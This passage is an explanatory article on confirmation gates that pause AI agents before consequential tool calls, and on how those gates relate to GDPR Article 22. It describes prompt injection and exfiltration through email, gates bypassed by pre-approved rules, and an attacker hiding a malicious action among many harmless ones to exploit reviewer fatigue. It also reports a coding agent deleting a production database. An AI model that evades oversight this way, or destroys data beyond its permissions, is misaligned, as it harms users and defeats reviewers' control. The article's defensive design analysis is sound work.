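# Human confirmation before AI agents act, and the EU's safeguards for automated decisions

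## What a confirmation gate is and what the GDPR calls an automated decision

A confirmation gate is a point where software holds an AI agent's requested action until a person approves, edits or rejects it. Companies put these gates before payments, deletions, outgoing messages and other steps that are hard to reverse. A gate can also matter under EU law, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people made by a machine alone. When an agent's action determines whether somebody gets a loan or a flat, it matters legally whether a person took a real part in the decision before it was issued.

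Engineers and legislators developed the idea of a human check separately. Article 22 of the GDPR dates from 2016, years before companies sold agents built on language models, and it serves a different purpose from an approval button.

### AI agents and tool calls

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. The agent splits a large task into subtasks and works through them in a planned order, with the language model directing the sequence. A language model alone only produces output for someone to read, but an agent can act through tool calls, which are structured requests to run an outside function, such as searching a database, sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file. The model writes the request, ordinary software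 around the model runs the function and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next request.

The AEPD illustrates this with a business trip. An agent finds a trip in an employee's calendar. It contacts accommodation services, looks up the exchange rate, checks transport routes and fetches a weather forecast. Then it makes a selection, buys the tickets and sends the employee the plan. Most of these calls only fetch information, and a mistake in one usually means a worse plan, though the AEPD warns that even a lookup sends information outside the organisation and may reveal personal data. Buying the tickets, however, spends money and commits the company to a booking.

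Most definitions of an agent depend on this power to change something outside the conversation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats the use of external tools as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, includes a system only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools, and write to a computer as well as read from it.

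Nannini and colleagues describe a range of independence, from agents that need a person to confirm every action to agents that run the whole chain of actions alone. Staufer and colleagues use a scale from earlier work that sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, adviser, approver or observer. A confirmation gate makes the user an approver for some actions, while the agent carries out the rest unattended.

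### Why a wrong action does more harm than a wrong answer

Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, that agent failures can do more damage because people have fewer chances to step in. For example, if a chatbot gives a wrong account number, the reader may notice the error while filling in the payment form, but if an agent uses that number in a tool call, the money goes to a stranger.

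Wrong answers can be more serious than a badly chosen hotel. The same review lists invented precedents in legal briefs and medical misdiagnoses. But a reader can check an answer before acting on it, while an agent acts without that check unless its designer provides for one.

An AI agent can act on a mistake that would only have been a bad suggestion in a chat window. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) mention a July 2025 case in which a Replit coding agent deleted a production database (one in live use). They attribute the incident to an overly broad configuration that gave the agent write access to live resources during a development task.

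Agents also read material that strangers have written. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or a database, and the agent follows them against the user's wishes. Bengio and colleagues call such attacks particularly hard to defend against because neither the user nor the developer controls the content. A model that behaves well in conversation also may not behave as well with tools. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying model does as a chatbot.

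A tool call counts as a consequential action if its effects are hard to undo, costly, or significant for a person. An action often has one of these properties without the others. Deleting a scratch file may be irreversible but trivial. An email refusing someone a flat costs nothing to send but may matter greatly to the person who receives it.

### What the gate does

The gate restores a person's chance to catch a mistake before it causes harm. When the agent requests a consequential action, the software holds the tool call and shows an approval prompt, a message that describes the action and asks for a decision. The person who answers, called the reviewer, can approve the action, change it (by correcting the amount, for example) or reject it. The action has no effect outside the system before the reviewer decides.

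A confirmation gate differs from a written instruction telling the agent to ask first because the software enforces the wait. The agent may misread an instruction, or an attacker may talk it out of complying. Wang and colleagues think relying on such instructions is about as good as having the agent promise to behave.

They also found that 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 had runtime approval, their name for a confirmation gate. Sixteen let the user limit which folders, services or networks the agent could reach, and 14 let the user write rules for the agent. These groups overlap heavily, so gates often work alongside other restrictions.

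Engineers want confirmation gates mainly to keep the user from harm. Wang and colleagues describe the stakes as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the user's data and infrastructure, and the central problem as judging whether an action matches what the user intended. They argue that a person has to take part because intent can only come from a person, since no model, however capable, can recover a preference that the user never stated. Their position paper relies on industry practice as evidence, though a company may have other reasons for adding a prompt, such as liability. The argument is convincing about why a user should confirm their own purchase, but much less so when the action concerns somebody else.

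### Article 22 in outline

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the EU's general law on personal data. Its aim, set out in its first article, is to protect the fundamental rights and freedoms of natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies. The data subject is the person whose data an organisation processes and, in the cases discussed here, about whom it makes a decision. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for the result. When a bank scores loan applicants, the bank is the controller and each applicant is a data subject.

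Article 22 gives data subjects the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the data subject has explicitly consented. When relying on a contract or consent, the controller must provide safeguards. At a minimum, data subjects must be able to ask for human intervention, give their side of the case and challenge the outcome. A law that authorises such decisions must itself lay down suitable safeguards.

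Much of what agents do falls outside Article 22. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that finds events online and sends employees summaries based on their declared interests, which involves no automated decision under that article. It adds that an agent with permission to send email can still expose personal data, a risk the controller has to manage under other parts of the GDPR. So a company may have good reason to gate an action that Article 22 does not cover. Conversely, an engineer looking for dangerous tool calls could easily overlook a letter of refusal, even though the refusal may be a decision that Article 22 covers.

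Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a human click can affect whether it applies. European regulators look for meaningful human involvement, which means that someone with the authority, competence and information to change the decision actually considers the case before the decision takes effect. A decision without such involvement is solely automated. This test is stricter than a literal reading of *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, in which Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public that processing is automated where it happens without human intervention. Read literally, that description would let any click take a decision outside Article 22.

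*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview that first appeared in 2019, observes that much automated decision-making in practice supplements human judgement and appears to escape the prohibition in Article 22. A controller that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore has a reason to put a person into the process and, if it bought the system for speed, to keep that person's part small.

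The wording of Article 22 may change, but the 2016 text applies until the EU institutions adopt an amendment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, including Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change to that article. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported a day later, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations between the institutions could begin once the European Parliament had settled its position.

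### The user, the employee and the data subject

The phrase "a human in the loop" can refer to any of three people in quite different positions.

The argument from intent, as Wang and colleagues present it, works for a user whose agent is about to buy them a train ticket. The approval prompt shows the date and the fare. The user knows which day they meant to travel, so they are well placed to spot a mistake, and if they approve the purchase without looking, they are the one left with a ticket for the wrong day.

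An employee who confirms a decision about someone else has no such advantage. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejection emails, and they flag Article 22 for this use. A recruiter who approves one of those emails acts for the employer, which is the controller, and may know only what the file and the prompt contain about the candidate. An employer can fully intend to send a rejection that is wrong, so the recruiter's intention is weak evidence that the decision is right. If the recruiter approves the email too quickly, the person harmed is the candidate, who never sees the prompt.

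A data subject who asks for a review after a decision does so without a prompt from the system. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a study first published in 2018, gives the example of a bank whose website automatically refuses a customer a loan. The bank could let the customer phone and have a human reconsider the refusal. By then the decision already stands, and the customer has to start the review, perhaps without knowing why the system refused the loan. This later review is what the GDPR means by human intervention, a safeguard for decisions that fall under Article 22. An employee's check before the refusal goes out can, if it is meaningful, keep the decision from being solely automated.

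Engineers built confirmation gates mainly to prevent damage to the user, while Article 22 protects the person a decision is about. A click can therefore serve the first purpose without serving the second. Suppose an employee sees a prompt with a drafted refusal and an email address, and must choose whether to send it. The employee can check that the address is right, that the message contains nobody else's data and that the tone is civil. Those checks protect the company from an embarrassing mistake, but they don't address whether the applicant should have been refused.

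### An invented example: the letting company

In this invented example, a letting company uses an AI agent to screen 400 rental applications a month for its flats, run credit checks and draft rejections. The company is the controller and the applicants are the data subjects. The tool call that sends a rejection is behind a confirmation gate, so an employee must click "approve" before each rejection goes out.

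## How an agent is paused before a tool call

The software around the language model, called the runtime, must intercept the letting company's rejection email before it goes out. Because the runtime does the sending, it can hold the model's request until an employee answers.

### One rejection email, step by step

After the agent finishes its credit check, the model writes a tool call. The call names a function, such as `send_email`, and gives its arguments, the values the function needs: the applicant's address, a subject line and the text of the refusal. It also includes an ID so that the runtime can later match an answer to the call.

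The runtime checks whether this call needs approval. LangChain is a toolkit for building agents, and its guide *Human-in-the-loop* describes how the developer lists tools by name and marks the ones that should pause. The letting company could require approval for `send_email` and let a credit lookup run without it.

If the call needs approval, the runtime saves the state of the run (the conversation so far, the pending call and the point the program had reached). The employee may answer within seconds or days later, and keeping the program running until then would be wasteful and fragile. LangChain stores the state under a thread ID, which the application must supply again to resume the right run. With the equivalent toolkit described in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a developer can save the state to a database or a queue and reload it later, even in a different process.

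The application then shows the approval prompt. LangChain's default text is a line announcing that the tool needs approval, followed by the tool's name and its arguments (what a good prompt should contain is a matter for later). The reviewer has up to four possible answers, depending on which ones the developer has allowed for that tool:

| Answer | What the runtime does | What the model receives |
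|---|---|---|
| Approve | Runs the call as the model wrote it | The function's result |
| Edit | Runs the call with the reviewer's arguments | The result, after a note that a reviewer replaced the call |
| Reject | Skips the call | An error, with the reviewer's reason if there is one |
| Respond | Skips the call | The reviewer's own message, marked as a successful result |

The last answer is for tools that only ask a person something. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the model would receive the refusal as a successful result. The letting company's agent might then record that the applicant had been told, even though no email was sent.

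After the reviewer answers, the same run continues from the saved state. If the reviewer rejects the call, the model receives the reason and can write another request. For example, if the employee rejects the email with the comment "this payslip is two years old, ask for a recent one", the model may draft a different message, which also pauses for review. If the reviewer gives no reason, LangChain sends the model a default message telling it that the tool did not run and not to retry the same call unless the user asks.

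In pseudocode, the cycle looks like this:

```
call = model.propose(history)            # function name, arguments, call ID

if needs_approval(call):
    save(run_id, history, call)
    show_prompt(reviewer, call)
    answer = wait(call.id, deadline)     # the program may stop and restart here
    if answer is missing:
        answer = reject("Nobody answered in time")
    log(reviewer, prompt_as_shown, answer, time)

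    if answer is reject:
        history.add(call.id, error(answer.reason))
        return to model
    if answer is edit:
        call.arguments = check(answer.arguments)

result = run_once(call)
log(call, result)
history.add(call.id, result)
return to model
```

Most of the engineering trouble hides in lines that look trivial here, especially `wait` and `run_once`.

### How existing tools build the pause

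Toolkits implement this cycle differently. AG-UI is a protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces, and its draft *Interrupt-Aware Run Lifecycle Proposal* says that agent frameworks share no standard way to handle such pauses. A company that changes toolkits may therefore get a confirmation step that gives reviewers different response options and fails in different ways.

LangGraph, LangChain's lower-level framework, has a function called `interrupt()` that a developer can place anywhere in the agent's code, including inside a tool. When called, it throws an exception, a signal that stops the running code. The runtime catches the exception, saves the state and waits. When the application supplies an answer, `interrupt()` returns it and the code continues. The answer can be a yes or no, a corrected draft or a form with typed fields.

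LangChain's ready-made gate, which offers the four answers in the table, is built on `interrupt()`. By default, it pauses once for all the gated calls in a model turn, and the application must return the answers in the same order as the calls. If the letting company's application mixed up the order, the approval for one applicant's email would be applied to another's. For new agents, LangChain now recommends a newer mode that pauses separately for each call and ties each answer to an ID. It plans to make this mode the default.

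In OpenAI's Agents SDK (a software development kit), a developer can require approval for a tool by setting its `needs_approval` option to true, or by supplying a function that determines this for each call from its arguments. In OpenAI's example, a call to send an email pauses only if the subject mentions a refund. The paused run returns a list of interruptions with the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments, and the application approves or rejects each one. An approval covers only the call with that ID unless the application extends it to future calls. Agents can also hand work to other agents, and the JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that a pause in any of them appears on the outermost run. The person who started the task can therefore respond without finding the agent that made the request.

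Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes with the prompt built in. Before running a project's tests, for example, the agent shows the user a short description, the exact command and a question asking whether to proceed. Anthropic shows this prompt with four options: yes, yes without asking again for similar commands, yes with a switch to a mode in which an automated classifier reviews actions in the user's place, and no. The user can attach a comment to a plain yes or no. If the user comments on a "no", the model receives the comment as the reason for the denial and the agent continues working. In the main conversation, a "no" without a comment stops the agent's turn.

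How long a "don't ask again" answer lasts depends on the tool. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, reading files needs no approval, permission to edit files lasts until the session ends, and permission to run a shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system) is saved permanently for the project. Claude Code offers to remember an answer only when the prompt can show everything the saved permission would allow.

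Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's software supply a function that receives each tool call needing a decision. The function can allow the call, with its original or changed input, or deny it. If it denies the call, the software passes the accompanying message to the model.

Amazon's Bedrock Agents service can pause an agent before a tool call in two ways. With user confirmation, the user accepts or declines the call as the agent wrote it. With return of control, the service sends the function's name and parameters to the customer's application, which can let a person change them and then runs the function itself. In that case, nobody reviews the call unless the application asks someone to.

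Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared specification for connecting models to outside systems. It is much less demanding than the products above. The July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls, and that applications make clear which tools the model can use. In technical specifications "should" marks only a recommendation, and the protocol reserves "must", which marks a requirement, for matters such as the metadata in each request. It also lets developers choose any form of user interaction. The wording on human review was the same in the November 2025 version, Model Context Protocol (2025). A product can therefore comply fully with the protocol and have no confirmation gate, so a buyer who reads "supports MCP" on a product sheet cannot tell from that whether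 anyone approves the calls.

### What people approve in practice

Wang and colleagues found confirmation gates in 15 of 21 systems (71 percent) from a catalogue of widely used coding, computer-use and enterprise agents. They worked from public documentation, engineering blogs and similar material, so they may have missed mechanisms that companies don't disclose. One researcher classified most of the material alone, with spot checks by a second. The figure is a fair indication that gates are normal in well-known products, but it doesn't measure what share of agents in use have one or what share of consequential actions a person approves. Several products also let users turn the gate off. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has an auto-run mode that skips all approvals, and GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has one called YOLO.

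Most of the 15 systems ask for approval of single commands or calls. Claude Code asks about shell commands, and ChatGPT asks about calls to outside services. Some systems ask about larger units of work. Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, presents a plan for approval before it starts and the finished code for review later. Other prompts concern what the agent can access. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, can ask for wider permissions, and OpenAI's Codex asks when an operation would leave its sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the agent's access.

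A single approval can cover one command, all uses of a tool, a whole plan or an entire session. Broader approvals interrupt the person less often, but they also let the agent take more actions that the person hasn't individually reviewed.

The simplest prompts let the user only allow or deny an action. The most common type in the survey also lets the user make an answer last for the session or permanently. LangChain is the survey's example of a prompt with three choices, which are to approve, edit or reject. Devin and Microsoft's Agent Framework let reviewers attach comments or changes, while Cursor's administrator settings have graded responses, including a warning and a requirement for stronger authentication. Wang and colleagues point out that every "always allow" click adds to the set of actions that run without review, and that few products help the user reduce it again.

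These designs suit a programmer who is tired of approving the same test command, but they are a poor fit for the letting company. If the employee clicked "always allow" on the first rejection email of the month, the other rejections would go out without anyone looking at them, even though the system would still have a confirmation gate and a record of a human approval. Approving a plan has a similar weakness, because an employee who approves "reject everyone whose income is below three times the rent" has considered the rule but not any individual applicant.

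### Keeping the gate out of the model's hands

A confirmation step reliably pauses an agent only if the runtime, not the model, enforces the wait. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, instructions to the model influence what it tries to do, but the surrounding program controls which actions are allowed.

A check must also be placed where it will run before the tool call. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that the company's automatic checks on user input run only for the first agent in a chain, and its checks on output run only for the agent that produces the final answer. An agent in the middle could send an email without triggering either, so OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that carries out the action.

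Settings elsewhere can also cause a well-placed gate to fail. In Anthropic's development kit, a call passes through a series of checks, and the developer's approval function comes last. Anthropic warns that calls to a tool already approved by an earlier rule never reach that function, so any check placed there is "silently bypassed". This can happen by accident if one developer adds the email tool to a list of trusted tools to speed up testing, while a colleague assumes that the approval function still checks every email. The order also offers some protection, because a rule that denies a call takes effect before any rule that allows it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) uses a similar order for its "approval gate" pattern, in which the software first blocks what is forbidden, then passes what is safe, and sends the rest to a person.

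Gates that recognise dangerous actions by the text of a command can also miss some, because the same program can often be started in more than one way. Anthropic tells users not to treat such a gate as a security boundary and recommends a sandbox, where the operating system limits file and network access however the command is written.

### Running what the person approved, and only once

The employee approves a particular email to a particular applicant, so the runtime must send exactly that email. By default, OpenAI ties each approval to one call ID, so the approval doesn't carry over to a later call with different arguments. When a company keeps approvals in a separate system, such as a ticketing tool, LangChain advises making a changed request a new job with its own approval instead of changing the old job when it resumes.

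Edits need care for the same reason. LangChain can check the reviewer's new arguments against the tool's expected format before the tool runs. It advises reviewers to edit conservatively, because after a large change the model may reconsider its approach and call the tool again. Partly to prevent this, LangChain adds a note to the edited call explaining that the replacement was intentional and that the model should not issue the original call again.

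LangChain's gate has a documented failure in which a tool can run even though the reviewer rejected the call. A developer can attach a condition to the gate so that only some calls to a tool pause, and the software evaluates the condition again when the run resumes. If the result is different, the software ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool. LangChain therefore requires the condition to return the same result for the same call. A condition that depends on the time of day or on a changing record is unsafe.

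Arguments can also become wrong while the run waits, even if they haven't changed. Over a long weekend, the applicant might send a new payslip, or the flat might go to somebody else. LangChain advises developers to reread outside facts such as prices, stock levels or policies after a long pause, before the action takes effect. The agent may have changed too, so OpenAI suggests storing a version marker with the saved state to prevent a task that began under one set of prompts and tools from resuming under an incompatible one. If the new facts change the case for the action, it makes sense to ask the reviewer again, since the earlier approval was based on facts that no longer hold.

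Resuming a run can also repeat work. In LangGraph, a resumed run restarts from the beginning of the node where it paused. A node is a self-contained unit of the program, and everything in it before the pause happens again. Suppose the letting company's developer wrote a node that adds a "rejected" entry to the applicant's file and then pauses for approval of the email. The file would contain the entry before anyone had approved the rejection, and it would have a second entry after the employee answered.

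LangChain recommends placing such side effects after the pause or in a separate node. Where that isn't possible, the operation should be idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting an applicant's status to "under review" is idempotent, but adding a line to a log of letters or paying out a deposit is not.

Even an action placed after the pause can run twice. If the program crashes after sending the email but before recording that it was sent, a retry sends it again. The receiving system then has to detect the duplicate, for example by the call's ID. LangChain also warns that in its newer mode, if several answers are sent together and one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their prompts still appear to be waiting. If a reviewer answers one of those prompts again, its tool runs a second time. The developer can avoid this by checking all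 the answers first or sending them one at a time.

### When nobody answers

An approval prompt may go unread because the reviewer is on holiday or the notification went to an old address, and designs differ on how long a run should wait. LangGraph waits indefinitely. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for websites and applications, offers one type of approval that can wait for months or years without keeping the agent running, and another that expires on a date set in advance. In Anthropic's kit, a request can also stay open indefinitely, and for long waits the developer can defer the call, shut the program down and resume later from the saved session.

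Whatever the time limit, silence must not count as approval. In its advice on security work, OpenAI tells developers to "fail closed", so that the action does not run if the review times out or becomes unavailable. When agents run unattended, Anthropic's software by default denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or person approves it. A stricter mode denies every call that would otherwise prompt for approval.

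Failing closed protects against a wrong action, but inaction can also do damage. A held payment may miss its deadline. If the letting company's gate holds a rejection for six weeks, the applicant is spared a wrong refusal but may turn down other flats while waiting. The gate's designer therefore has to decide who hears about an unanswered prompt, when they hear about it, and what the software does in the meantime.

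### Recording who saw what

The saved state lets the agent continue, but it is a poor record of the review. In LangChain, for example, after a reviewer edits a call, the model's message in the conversation still contains the original call. The version that ran appears only in the accompanying note, which a developer can switch off. Someone who later read only the model's message could conclude that the company had sent a letter it never sent.

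OpenAI recommends recording decisions and what happened when the action ran. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) likewise includes auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. For a confirmation gate, a useful log entry would contain the proposed call, the prompt exactly as the reviewer saw it, the reviewer's identity and answer, the times of the prompt and answer, and the call that ran, with its result. It should also mark approvals that came from a saved rule, so that readers of the log don't mistake them for new decisions by the reviewer.

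The prompt as displayed is the part of the log that developers can most easily leave out, because the software needs only the answer to proceed. But if a rejected applicant complains, the letting company will have to establish whether its employee's screen showed the credit report or just an email address and a button. The log will contain personal data about the applicant and the employee, so the company also has to restrict access to it and limit how long it keeps the data.

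## How a system decides which actions need confirmation

The letting company's developer required confirmation for `send_email` but not for the credit lookup. That choice is easy with two tools, but an agent with a browser and a command line can take more actions than anyone could list in advance. Most products therefore combine fixed rules with a way of judging the calls that no rule covers.

### Fixed rules and the usual criteria

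Systems usually apply deny rules before allow rules, as Anthropic's development kit does, and a person decides on calls that match neither. Suppose the letting company allows all email to applicants but denies any email with a credit report attached. If the agent tries to email a credit report to an applicant, both rules match, and the system blocks the email because the deny rule comes first.

Allow rules suit calls that can't change anything. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the coding agent's built-in allow list covers file reads, text searches and similar tools. These rules apply to one call at a time, so a series of permitted calls can still cause harm together.

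For other calls, designers mostly look at whether someone can undo the action, how much harm it could do, and whether it sends data outside the organisation. In its automatic mode, Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because the programmer can review those edits in version control (software that keeps earlier versions). The AEPD recommends making certain agent actions reversible by design, which can also reduce the number of confirmation prompts. If the letting company's mail server held every rejection for a day, an employee could recall a mistaken one before the applicant read it.

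An agent can leak private information just by opening a web page, because the address can carry that information to whoever runs the site. OpenAI therefore checks addresses before an agent loads them automatically. If a separate index of public pages contains the exact address, the agent may open it. Otherwise the software has the agent try a different site, or warns the user and waits for them to act.

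The rejection email goes to the person it concerns and contains only that person's data, so it can look harmless by these criteria unless the designer counts harm to the applicant.

### From Operator's three tiers to user-set permissions

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by reading screenshots and clicking, in January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a policy that ranked tasks and actions by the potential harm to the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse it. The policy led to three kinds of safeguard:

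- **Confirm.** The agent asked before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event.
- **Supervise.** On sensitive sites such as email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.
- **Refuse.** The agent declined banking transactions and share trading. It also declined high-stakes decisions, for which OpenAI gave the example of deciding on a job application.

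OpenAI ran the agent without safeguards on 100 typical requests, and it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

That estimate depends heavily on the user. On a separate set of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. At that rate, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they see to reduce the risk by 90%. The agent asked because OpenAI had trained it to, which is a weaker safeguard than a pause enforced by the runtime. On a test of tasks it should refuse, it refused 94%.

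ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator in July 2025, kept the same tiers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of relevant cases overall and in 100% of those involving a financial transaction. In all ten manual tests, it refused to make high-stakes decisions, such as those about housing, employment or credit, from highly sensitive personal data. It would therefore have refused some requests to screen tenants, though perhaps not those based only on payslips and references.

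OpenAI's current agents, called dots, give users more say over which actions need confirmation. They run continuously and work across the apps the user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what a dot can do on its own and can add custom rules. A separate check takes place before a dot acts.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that users must still approve each purchase. They review the items, the total and the card, then approve with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. With a monthly limit of €200, for example, a user would make one decision in advance instead of approving many small purchases.

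### The Rule of 2

The criteria so far apply to single actions. The AEPD also recommends looking at what an agent can do as a whole, using a test called the Rule of 2. It comes from browser security, where engineers formulated it in 2021, and several groups have since adapted it to AI agents. The test concerns three properties:

1. The agent processes input that nobody controls, such as incoming email.
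2. The agent can reach sensitive information.
3. The agent can act automatically, inside or outside the organisation.

An agent may have at most two of these three properties without human supervision. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers email. A stranger can write anything to it, including hidden instructions. If the agent can also search the user's files and send replies unattended, the stranger can ask for the files and receive them. Removing any one of the properties prevents this.

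The AEPD describes what each permitted pair requires. If the agent reads uncontrolled input and can reach sensitive information, a person must supervise any action that has an effect. If it reads uncontrolled input and acts automatically, it must have no access to sensitive or personal data. If it can reach sensitive information and acts automatically, it needs guarantees that the information it works with is intact and secure.

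The letting company's agent has all three properties because it reads documents that applicants upload, fetches credit reports, and sends email. The company needs the documents and the reports, so under the rule, `send_email` needs human confirmation.

The AEPD calls the Rule of 2 a minimum, focused on cybersecurity. Data protection also requires, for example, that the input to a decision about a person be complete, up to date and free of bias. An agent can satisfy the Rule of 2 and still reject an applicant based on a two-year-old payslip. The rule also counts human supervision as a safeguard regardless of how well the person supervises.

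### What a prompt is worth

An expected-value calculation can include the reviewer's performance. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, q the share of wrong actions the reviewer stops, and c the loss from interrupting them.

```
cost without a prompt:   p × L
cost with a prompt:      p × L × (1 − q) + c

ask when                 p × L × q > c
```

Suppose one action in 200 is wrong, a wrong action costs €2,000, and each confirmation prompt takes about a minute of a reviewer's time, which costs €0.50 at €30 an hour. Without a prompt, the expected loss is €10 per action. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the prompt prevents €8 of that loss, far more than it costs. If the reviewer catches only 5%, it prevents €0.50 and just breaks even. A 5% catch rate is realistic. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default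 in Claude Code* (2026), testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped about 5% of dangerous commands.

The formula leaves out the loss when a reviewer mistakenly stops a correct action. It also treats the review cost c and the catch rate q as independent, although a reviewer who spends longer on a case will probably catch more errors. Ten minutes with an applicant's file would cost €5, but would still be worth it if it raised the catch rate from 5% to 80%.

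The value of a prompt depends heavily on whose loss L includes. Wrongly rejecting an applicant may cost the letting company only €20, because somebody else will take the flat. At a catch rate of 80%, the prompt is then worth €0.08, so the company would skip it. If the applicant loses €2,000, including that loss raises the prompt's value to about €8. Article 22's safeguards don't depend on such a calculation, but a company that considers only its own losses when deciding which actions need confirmation may never show an employee the refusals that the article is about.

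The formula also treats each prompt separately, although the catch rate depends partly on how many others the reviewer has seen. Suppose an employee answers 20 prompts a day like the one above and catches 80% of errors. The prompts prevent €160 of expected loss and cost €10, for a net gain of €150. The company then adds 80 prompts for minor actions, each with an expected loss of €1. If the catch rate stayed at 80%, each new prompt would prevent €0.80 of expected loss and cost €0.50, so all 80 would be worth adding under the formula.

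Now suppose answering 100 prompts a day halves the employee's catch rate to 40%. The original 20 prompts then prevent €80 of loss and the new ones €32, while the interruptions cost €50. The net gain falls from €150 to €62, even though each new prompt looked worthwhile when the company considered it alone. An extra prompt is worth adding only if its own net value is greater than the value it takes away from the others.

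### A reviewer with limited capacity

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this effect for a coding agent. Turan labelled 125 possible actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Many were deliberately hard to judge, such as a disguised deletion command or a routine command that looked alarming. An automated guard combining fixed rules and a language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100, and actions above a chosen threshold went to a reviewer.

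To catch every dangerous action in this set, the guard had to send practically all the safe ones to the reviewer as well. This is partly because "risky" has no agreed meaning. Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic role labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Because the reviewers were simulated, the agreement figure is only a rough guide to how much people would disagree.

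In the main simulation, the reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. Each further review lowered their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. Turan varied the share of actions that the guard passed on to the reviewer.

| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Share of actions to pass on for the best result | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
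|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, more danger got through when the reviewer saw every action than when they saw about two-thirds of them. The simulation involved no people, and Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. Turan also labelled two-thirds of the test actions dangerous, so the percentages aren't a guide to ordinary work. The simulation does show how a stricter gate can be less safe if the reviewer tires.

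An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the reviewer tired after 25 reviews and the guard sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success. With a guard that sent 26%, the chance stayed at zero until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. By 250, both guards did equally badly.

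### When to ask during a long task

A system also has to choose when to ask. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which an early mistake spoils the later steps. They first watched eight people use existing agents, and seven disliked having to check the work only at the end. Participants who found a wrong result usually looked through the steps from the start to find the first error, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

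Their model turns this behaviour into a scheduling problem. Each step has some probability of being right, and after one wrong step the rest count as wrong too. If the user has verified everything up to step i, the expected time to finish with the next check at step j is:

```
T(i, j) =  time to confirm step j
         + P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × best time from j
         + sum over each possible first wrong step m of
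             P(first error is at m) × [ time to find it
                                      + time to correct it
                                      + time to redo steps m to j
                                      + best time from m−1 ]
```

The program works backwards from the last step, which the user always checks, and at each step finds the next checkpoint that minimises the total time. In one worked example with five steps, all the time values are equal, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time, and the others succeed 85% or 90% of the time. The best plan from step 1 is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5, so the user checks more often near the less reliable steps.

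Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task both with checks at the points the model chose and with a single check at the end. One extra trial contained no error, so that participants wouldn't expect one every time.

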